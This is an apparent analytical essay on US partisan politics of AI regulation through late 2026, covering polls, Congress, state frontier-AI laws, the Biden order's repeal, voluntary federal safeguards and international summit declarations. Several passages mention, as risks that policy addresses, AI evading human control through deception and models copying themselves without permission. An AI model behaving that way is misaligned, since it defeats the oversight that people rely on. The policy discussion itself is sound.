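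Democrats are more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively. In Pew figures reported by Tech Brew, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to do so, compared with 36% who trusted the US government. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU, while 54% trusted the US government. An American advocate who holds up the EU's AI law as a model would therefore appeal mainly to Democrats.

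## Where officeholders stand, by party

Republican and Democratic politicians seem further apart on AI than their voters are. The difference is clearer in what they say than in how they vote, partly because Congress has held few votes on AI safety.

### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of elected officials from counties, cities and townships. The survey had 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Both waves included the same question about whether the government should regulate AI.

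| Officials who think government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |
| Partisan gap | 32 points | 16 points | −16 points |

The partisan gap in 2022 was close to the 29-point gap on formal regulation that Jacobson and her colleagues found among state legislators at about the same time. It halved within a year, mostly because Republicans changed their minds. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

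Democrats and Republicans expected similar effects from AI, but Democrats were more supportive of most of the proposed policies, including rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Many officials probably held these views loosely, since 52% of those surveyed said they did not know enough to make decisions about AI and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. The survey's second wave came before Biden's executive order and well before Trump's return to office, so it cannot show how Republican officials responded once their party's president opposed regulation.

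### What members of Congress say

Public positions on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines. Around early June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, searched for public statements and bills on AI from as many members as possible. She found enough to classify 256 of them, a little under half of Congress, as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. She then emailed every member to check her ratings, and adjusted them after ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

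Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

Mathur calls her method "inherently subjective", and her categories are very broad. She counted an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, supporting faster permits for AI infrastructure as a sign of a positive attitude, and sponsorship of a bill to preserve state AI laws as a sign of a critical one. A senator could consistently support faster permits, state laws and mandatory tests for frontier models. The record is therefore better evidence of how members feel about the AI industry than of what they would do about severe risks. Members with strong opinions are also more likely to have said something she could find, so the rest of Congress may be less divided.

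Mathur had originally rated a dozen more Democrats as critical, but their staff replied to her emails that the label was too simple. One of these Democrats, Dave Min of California, had warned of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI. She moved him to mixed after he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation". Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member rated as more positive.

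The parties in Congress used to cooperate more on AI. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, who all backed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term "really set things back". His account fits the theory that partisans take cues from their party's leaders, but he is criticizing a president of the other party, and the record of officeholders' positions has no earlier version to check his account against.

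### The 99–1 vote

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) recounts. House Republicans had proposed the ban.

The margin overstates how united the Senate was. Just before the vote, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn announced a deal on the moratorium with Texas Republican Ted Cruz. She abandoned it less than 24 hours later, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Once the moratorium was clearly going to fail, its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for it.

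Opponents of the ban also had different reasons. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, said people wanted protection from the abuse of AI. That November, when Republicans revived the idea, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected that states must keep the right to make their own laws. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes both.

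The vote shows that hardly any senator wanted to be seen blocking state laws without offering a replacement. It has also made compromise harder. Joel Thayer, who heads a technology policy group, told Broadband Breakfast that opponents now label even narrow preemption proposals "a gift to big tech" before anyone seriously discusses what the proposals would do.

### State laws on frontier AI

Illinois offers the best evidence of Republican support for a frontier AI law. SB 315 passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). No House Republican voted against it, and at most five Senate Republicans did. The law requires the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to pay for an annual independent safety audit, which no other state had required.

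The bill had an easier path than most. OpenAI joined Anthropic in supporting it, the Daily Herald reported. Senate Republicans also helped shape it. One of them, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others then requested amendments that specified who could do the audits, protected companies' confidential information and delayed the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This happened in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and Trump's description of the warnings about AI as a hoax.

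In California and New York, where Democrats control the legislature, Democratic governors were a bigger obstacle to the sponsors of AI safety bills than Republicans were. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York tried to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's milder SB 53, a change that Transformer described as gutting the bill.

### Bipartisan bills in Congress

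Several bills on frontier AI have sponsors in both parties. The table draws mainly on *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the proposals by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Incident reports, independent audits, and emergency powers to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk; limits state regulation of developers |
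| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Lets victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers |
| AI LEAD Act | Dick Durbin (D), Josh Hawley (R) | Classifies AI systems as products |

Republican support does not seem to extend to a ban on superintelligence, since the sponsors Crowell & Moring name for the Sanders–Casar bill are all on the left. Bipartisan bills can still be strict. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing a model or even using it internally.

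A bill can be bipartisan without much support in either party. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors in November, out of 435 House members. By contrast, the Senate has voted 73–25 to advance a bipartisan bill that includes protection for electricity customers from data center costs. All these bills will expire when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

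### Divisions among Republicans

Trump's technology advisers, led by David Sacks, want as few rules on AI as possible. Populist conservatives disagree, because they distrust large technology companies and worry about what AI will do to children, jobs and religious life. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented "Big Tech", whose interests conflicted with those of Trump's voters.

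Hawley is the most active of the populists in the Senate. Both of his bills in the table would hold companies responsible through liability law, which needs less new bureaucracy than a regulator. Florida governor Ron DeSantis, whom many expect to run for president, is the most prominent Republican to distance himself from Trump on AI, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, went furthest by supporting the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, as did Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*).

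The populists' influence on the White House is doubtful. Humans First, a conservative group chaired by the longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, has organized protests against data centers and says it speaks for Trump's base. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* cites a source who said nobody in the group had any access to the White House. Critics accuse the group of being a front for the left. Governors seem to have more room to act. Greg Abbott of Texas had welcomed data centers, but in August he froze new connections to the state's electricity grid.

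### Divisions among Democrats

Most Democrats in Congress say they want guardrails but disagree about how strict they should be. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants the party to start with a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey has proposed voluntary security standards for AI agents. Others would make AI companies obtain a federal charter, as banks do.

Campaign money gives some Democrats a reason to be cautious about regulating AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the industry's election spending "obviously affects members of Congress". Several Democrats also share the Republican concern about falling behind China, and many do not want voters to think they oppose technology. Labor unions and environmental groups press Democrats to regulate, because AI threatens jobs and data centers use a lot of power.

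Democrats also argue over data centers. Governor Hochul imposed a one-year moratorium on them in New York. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had wanted a three-year moratorium, is campaigning for Hochul to sign a broader law.

### Was this "the AI election"?

By 4 December 2026 the Democrats had won 260 House seats and the Republicans 173 (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). These totals use Associated Press race calls, and not every state has certified its results. Minnesota expects to certify, on 8 December, a recount in a district that the Democrats won by 317 votes (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans will probably win them. Democrats will control 56 of the 100 Senate seats (CNA, *US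 Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*).

Many of the winners campaigned on some aspect of AI. Manny Rutinel of Colorado made his work on state AI laws central to his House campaign, while Sherrod Brown drew on unease about data centers to win back a Senate seat in Ohio, according to Miller and colleagues. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, opposed a local data center and called for a pause in AI development. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, also won a House seat. A Montana campaign ran an advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

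As in earlier polls, few voters put AI first. In a New York Times/Siena poll, less than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their vote, compared with 22% for the economy (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). After the results, Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters were angry about the cost of living, corruption and the war with Iran (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*).

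An NBC News exit poll seems to contradict this: 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. But voters could say that about many issues, whereas the Times/Siena poll made them choose one.

Campaigns took AI more seriously than the polls might suggest. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, ahead of crime. In the final week, Democrats launched $4 million of ads about AI in four competitive House districts, according to Curi's *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026). Even winning all four would be weak evidence that the ads worked, because the party gained more than 40 House seats nationwide. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a small group of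 voters who care intensely about AI can still swing an election. This is plausible, since single-issue voters matter on guns and abortion, but his organization uses the claim to raise money.

Politicians may act on the belief that AI moved votes whether or not it did. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Democrats see an opportunity, and *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that voters backed guardrails in the midterms and that the party should not wait until 2028 to deliver them. Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Republican, but the more Democrats claim AI safety as their own issue, the harder it may become to find Republican partners like Obernolte.

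### What the new Congress can pass

If all 56 Democrats in the Senate supported an AI bill, they would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a final vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives.

Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat will free Republicans to defy Trump and may lead Trump to change course. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious and lists children's online safety and limits on chip exports as the most likely subjects for new laws. Four Republican votes in the Senate look attainable, given Hawley's record. Trump's signature is much less certain, because he recently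 wrote that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

Federal preemption of state laws may be the hardest point to settle. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats will refuse a broad override of state laws and that Trump is unlikely to sign a bill that leaves them in place. Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the same agency, thinks the two sides might agree to preempt only state rules on safety testing. Safety advocates would then have to decide whether to accept a federal test in exchange for giving up the audits they had just won in Illinois.

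Democrats can investigate without Trump's consent. Their House committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January they will be able to issue subpoenas.

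## The Biden executive order, its repeal and federal policy since

Because Congress has passed few laws on AI, presidents have made most federal policy by executive order. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an order that required safety reports on the most powerful models and included provisions on civil rights, labor and privacy. Donald Trump repealed it on his first day back in office. His administration ended the reporting requirement and reversed the policy on equity, but it kept testing frontier models. In 2026 it began asking companies to accept safeguards voluntarily.

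### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied its strictest safety provisions to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such threats were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The legal definition therefore included loss of control, a central worry of AI safety advocates.

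The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of these models report:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior and other flaws, and what the company had done about them.

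Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. Developers did not need government permission to release a model.

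Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to direct industry for national defense. For planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, he used a law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

A separate principle committed the government to "advancing equity and civil rights". It named hiring, housing and health care as areas where AI had deepened discrimination and built on Biden's earlier order on racial equity. Other principles covered privacy, consumer protection and workers' right to bargain collectively. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on how agencies used AI in areas such as government benefits, and to a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs.

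Biden's executive order included both safety reporting requirements and equity provisions, though the two had little to do with each other in practice. Companies training frontier models had to file the safety reports, while the equity provisions mostly concerned agencies, employers and hospitals that used much simpler systems.

### The promise to repeal it

At a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican convention made repeal part of the party's platform on 15 July 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. In the platform, the party called the order "dangerous" and said it held back innovation and forced "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The party promised to support AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

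AI was not yet a top concern for voters, as Fortune (2024) noted. The party had therefore taken a formal position before most of its supporters had much reason to form one. According to cue theory, this is when politicians have the most influence.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 (Counsel Stack), the 59th entry in a list of Biden's actions that he canceled together. In a replacement order signed later that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register (2025)). The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), made American dominance the goal and called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

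### Which parts drew the attack

The Republican platform's phrase "Radical Leftwing ideas" fits the order's provisions on racial equity and collective bargaining far better than those on testing for biological weapons, though the platform did not name the provisions it meant. Six months later, the White House made a similar complaint about "social agendas".

The claim that the order hindered innovation more likely refers to the reporting requirement, because that applied directly to developers. Critics also thought the order was too stringent and might cause the United States to lose its lead over China, according to the Washington Examiner (2024). These are objections to regulation, and someone could hold them while supporting government tests that are voluntary for companies.

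Some critics objected to how Biden had acted. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute, criticized him for exerting "so much unilateral authority" through a 110-page order instead of first working with Congress. Thierer said this "quickly politicized" the issue and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. But members of both parties on the 2024 House task force agreed on a set of recommendations after Biden signed the order, which is hard to reconcile with Thierer's claim. Trump has also made most of his own AI policy by executive order.

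Another reason for the repeal was probably that Biden had signed the order. It was 59th on a list of cancellations, so his signature may have been the main reason. But Trump had singled the order out during the campaign, and he kept some of Biden's AI policies. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* notes, for example, that his administration kept the policy of using federal land for data centers.

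Safety testing itself is the least likely target, because the government kept doing it. The platform's sentence on the order also doesn't mention extinction, AI safety advocates or effective altruism. The advocates' warnings may have encouraged Biden to act, but these early Republican objections were to regulation, left-wing policy and censorship.

### Federal policy after the repeal

Since the repeal, the Trump administration has rejected binding safety rules, renamed the bodies that do safety testing, and adopted some safeguards, but only voluntary ones.

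| Date | Federal action | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Repeal of Biden's order | Rejected: mandatory reporting ends |
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute gets its first new name | Renamed: testing continues |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Partly adopted: tests for national security risks |
| July 2025 | "Woke AI" order | Unaffected: the target is political bias |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Rejected: challenges to state laws |
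| March 2026 | Legislative framework | Rejected for states: a national standard would override their laws |
| June 2026 | Commerce Department restrictions on Anthropic | Rejected: follow a dispute over the company's safeguards |
| June 2026 | Order on reviewing models before release | Adopted, but voluntary |
| September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | Adopted, but voluntary |
| By October 2026 | Institute gets its second new name | Renamed: its reports had already stopped |

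### The AI Safety Institute's two renamings

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department to test advanced models and develop standards for them. Under a draft press release from May 2025, it would have become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, with largely the same duties (Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025)). The name announced in June was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), without the word "safety."

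Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security". But the center would still evaluate models for risks, make voluntary agreements with companies and write security guidance. FedScoop judged its main role more or less unchanged.

Observers disagreed about whether the institute's new name mattered. MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of its core mission and credited support from both parties in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group ARI. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risks toward speed and global competition.

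For the first year, the center's work supported MacKenzie's view. Defense, energy and health agencies helped test models for national security risks through a taskforce that kept growing, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. In July 2026 the center was still testing unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns* reports.

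In May 2026, NIST also removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 outside organizations. NIST said the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption (The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026)). The consortium kept task groups on risks, chemical and biological security, and even bias. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's earlier meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety work the change affected.

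CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired and fired one within days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House was planning to move three of the center's senior officials closer to the president's advisers (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

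ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report, adds that the center had no permanent head in November and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear that the center's findings will be softened to suit the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money and influence.

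Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, before the second renaming, so the new name did not cause their absence. The loss of published results is a bigger change than either renaming because outsiders cannot check what the government finds or whether a company changes a model in response.

### The Action Plan and the order against state laws

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which the White House dates to 23 July. The plan prioritized faster innovation and building data centers, and directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It departed from Biden's policy on equity and called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which Biden's order had listed among his administration's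 steps on equity.

The "woke AI" order required language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Together the two documents are the clearest sign that the administration could separate the safety and equity parts of Biden's policy, since it kept some of the safety parts while attacking the equity parts.

Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, did not distinguish safety laws from other state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its two main measures. The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department was to identify conflicting state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The stated objection was to the cost of complying with many different laws. States were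 by then writing the binding rules for frontier developers that the federal government lacked, so the order threatened safety regulation too.

Trump's order also divided Republicans, five months after the Senate's 99–1 vote. Six days before he signed it, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had proposed an AI "Bill of Rights" for consumers. DeSantis thought his proposals were consistent with the order but added, "clearly, we have a right to do this" (Mondaq's *NIST Expands Federal AI Capacity; Florida Proposes AI Bill Of Rights*). In March 2026 the White House pursued the same aim through Congress, proposing a legislative framework that would replace many state laws with a national standard.

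### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The administration's conflict with Anthropic was about a different kind of safeguard: the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In June 2026, after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its models, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting the company, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), which credits the news agency UPI.

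In this case the government objected, as a customer, to a supplier's limits, which is a separate matter from whether developers should test their models. CAISI was still working with Anthropic in July, and the company signed Trump's accord in September. It is also hard to infer the administration's views on safety from the dispute, because Anthropic was a political opponent as well as a supplier and was paying for much of the election campaign for stricter AI rules.

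### Voluntary review and the September accord

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Companies can decline to take part. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead (Fortune (2026)). The signed order still described light regulation as a source of American leadership, as w.media's *Trump’s Executive Order frames U.S. AI policy around deregulation* (2026) explains, and much of it dealt with federal cybersecurity.

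The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, after the summer's hacking incidents and Amodei's call for a slower pace. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) sets out its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking that the company did not intend;
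- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for oversight.

These commitments cover several of the dangers that Biden's reporting rules addressed. They also include an outside auditor, which those rules did not require. But the accord is voluntary, and the auditor reports to the company's board, whereas Biden's order sent test results to the government. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. RedState, a conservative outlet that welcomed the accord, noted that it set no standards for the auditors.

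By December the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies at the meeting. RedState's list of signatories also includes the leaders of Amazon and Microsoft. None of the deadlines has passed, so the accord has not yet produced anything that could be compared with a binding rule.

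Several officials have openly said they prefer cooperation to compulsion. The vice president said so at the accord's launch, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. David Sacks, who stepped down as AI czar earlier this year but still advises the president, has backed a slowdown, as long as the companies do it themselves. He told their leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton, the new czar, calls AI a national security issue but rejects a pause, arguing that other countries would keep going.

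Clayton leads a "Super Intelligence Force", which has 120 days to recommend policy on matters including biosecurity and how companies report hacks. The force takes its name from another order of 29 September, which required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office to match but did not change the office's programs (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026)).

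This renaming could matter more for party politics than the others, because some advocates want to ban superintelligence in the older sense of the word. A Republican who supports such a ban now has to explain why he opposes superintelligence when the president uses the word approvingly.

### Would a separate safety order have lasted?

Biden put safety and equity in one order, and the Republican Party then adopted a platform that attacked the whole order as left-wing. A separate order on safety might have stayed out of party politics, and state laws give this idea some support. Idaho's bill on risk software passed unanimously after its anti-bias requirement was removed, and Illinois's frontier AI law, which focused on catastrophic risks, had almost no Republican opposition.

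Legislators in Idaho and Illinois could negotiate over the text before they voted, but Republicans in Washington could only react to the order Biden had signed. An order limited to safety would still have carried Biden's name, imposed reporting requirements on companies and used the Defense Production Act, so Trump might have canceled it anyway. He could have cut the equity provisions and kept the reporting requirements, but he did not. His later insistence on voluntary measures suggests that he would have objected to mandatory reporting even without the equity provisions.

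The order's effect on voters is just as uncertain. Republicans stopped being the more worried party between 2023 and June 2025, a shift in the direction cue theory would predict after their leaders attacked an AI order. But over the same period, ChatGPT became part of everyday life and the presidency passed from one party to the other. No poll separates the effect of the Republican platform from either of these changes, and Biden issued no second order on safety alone for comparison.

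## Governments' retreat from safety language at international summits

Governments outside the United States also moved away from the language of AI safety, so American party politics cannot fully explain the change. Governments held four international summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. They warned of catastrophic harm at the first, but the declaration from the fourth does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

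### The four declarations

The comparison below uses the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the Paris statement (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). For Paris, Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* gives 61 signatory countries, while the Canadian copy lists 58 and two regional bodies. The number of New Delhi signatories rose to 91 after the summit, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

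| Summit | Signatories | Missing among the US, UK and China | Severe risks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | "Catastrophic" harm, including from cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China | "Severe" risks from chemical and biological weapons and from AI that evades human oversight |
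| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | US and UK | None |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organizations | None | None |

At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They also discussed bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, so those subjects were not new to later summits. They promised to build a shared understanding of the risks and to write their own policies in response, but accepted no binding rules.

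Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, ministers told the UK Parliament. Ten countries and the EU backed cooperation on safety testing with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China did not join the agreement.

In Seoul, governments used milder language without weakening their policy. The organizers dropped "safety" from the summit's title and made it one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity. The ministers no longer wrote of catastrophe, but they described the dangers more precisely than governments had at Bletchley, including models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive people or copy themselves without permission. They also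 planned to identify when a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* reports that ten countries agreed to start a network of AI safety institutes.

In Paris, governments weakened both their language and their policy on severe risks. The signatories praised the earlier summits in a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on risks to the reliability of information. They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. Their new projects were a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs.

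*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that many companies had kept the safety commitments they signed in Seoul, but none presented its safety framework in Paris. Participants discussed losing control of AI mostly at side events. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was too vague, and Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

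A year later in New Delhi, governments recognized the importance of "security in AI systems" and of voluntary measures led by industry, but named no particular danger. The closest they came to a safety project was the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary shared collection of tools, benchmarks and advice. The same security paragraph appears in a draft of 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), so negotiators had settled its wording before the summit. But that draft was already a revision, so governments may have removed stronger wording earlier.

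### Vance in Paris

Three weeks after Trump took office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025), a favorable account that quotes the speech at length, lists his four goals: keeping American AI the world standard, avoiding excessive regulation, preventing ideological bias and censorship, and favoring workers.

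Vance argued against strict rules, saying that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies. Critics of AI safety advocacy raise the same suspicion of regulatory capture. He also objected to European rules on online content and data protection, and warned countries against depending on technology from authoritarian governments. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model the month before, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 17%, DW reports.

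His best-known line was that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He named no AI safety measure he wanted to keep, but he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Amit Elazari, who heads a policy intelligence company and attended the summit, told CyberScoop that the administration was open to safety and security protections when they served its broader aims.

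### Why the US and UK did not sign

The American government did not explain why it refused to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the government reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral action and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The declaration contained no warnings of catastrophe, so they cannot have been the reason for the refusal.

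Britain had nearly the opposite complaint. A government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security. The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). In a letter that July, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

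Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was hard to identify what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Many commentators suspected that Britain wanted to please Trump and avoid tariffs. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* casts doubt on that motive and points instead to domestic policy, including the government's hope that AI would bring economic growth. Britain had also delayed its AI bill indefinitely.

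A year later, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is another reason to doubt that the official reasons fully explain its refusal to sign the Paris one. The New Delhi declaration has a section on security but no more practical detail on global governance than the Paris declaration, so by those reasons Britain should have found it hard to sign too.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

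Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI.

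The UK's AI Security Institute continued to work on severe risks, including loss of control. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models could copy themselves and spread without permission. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

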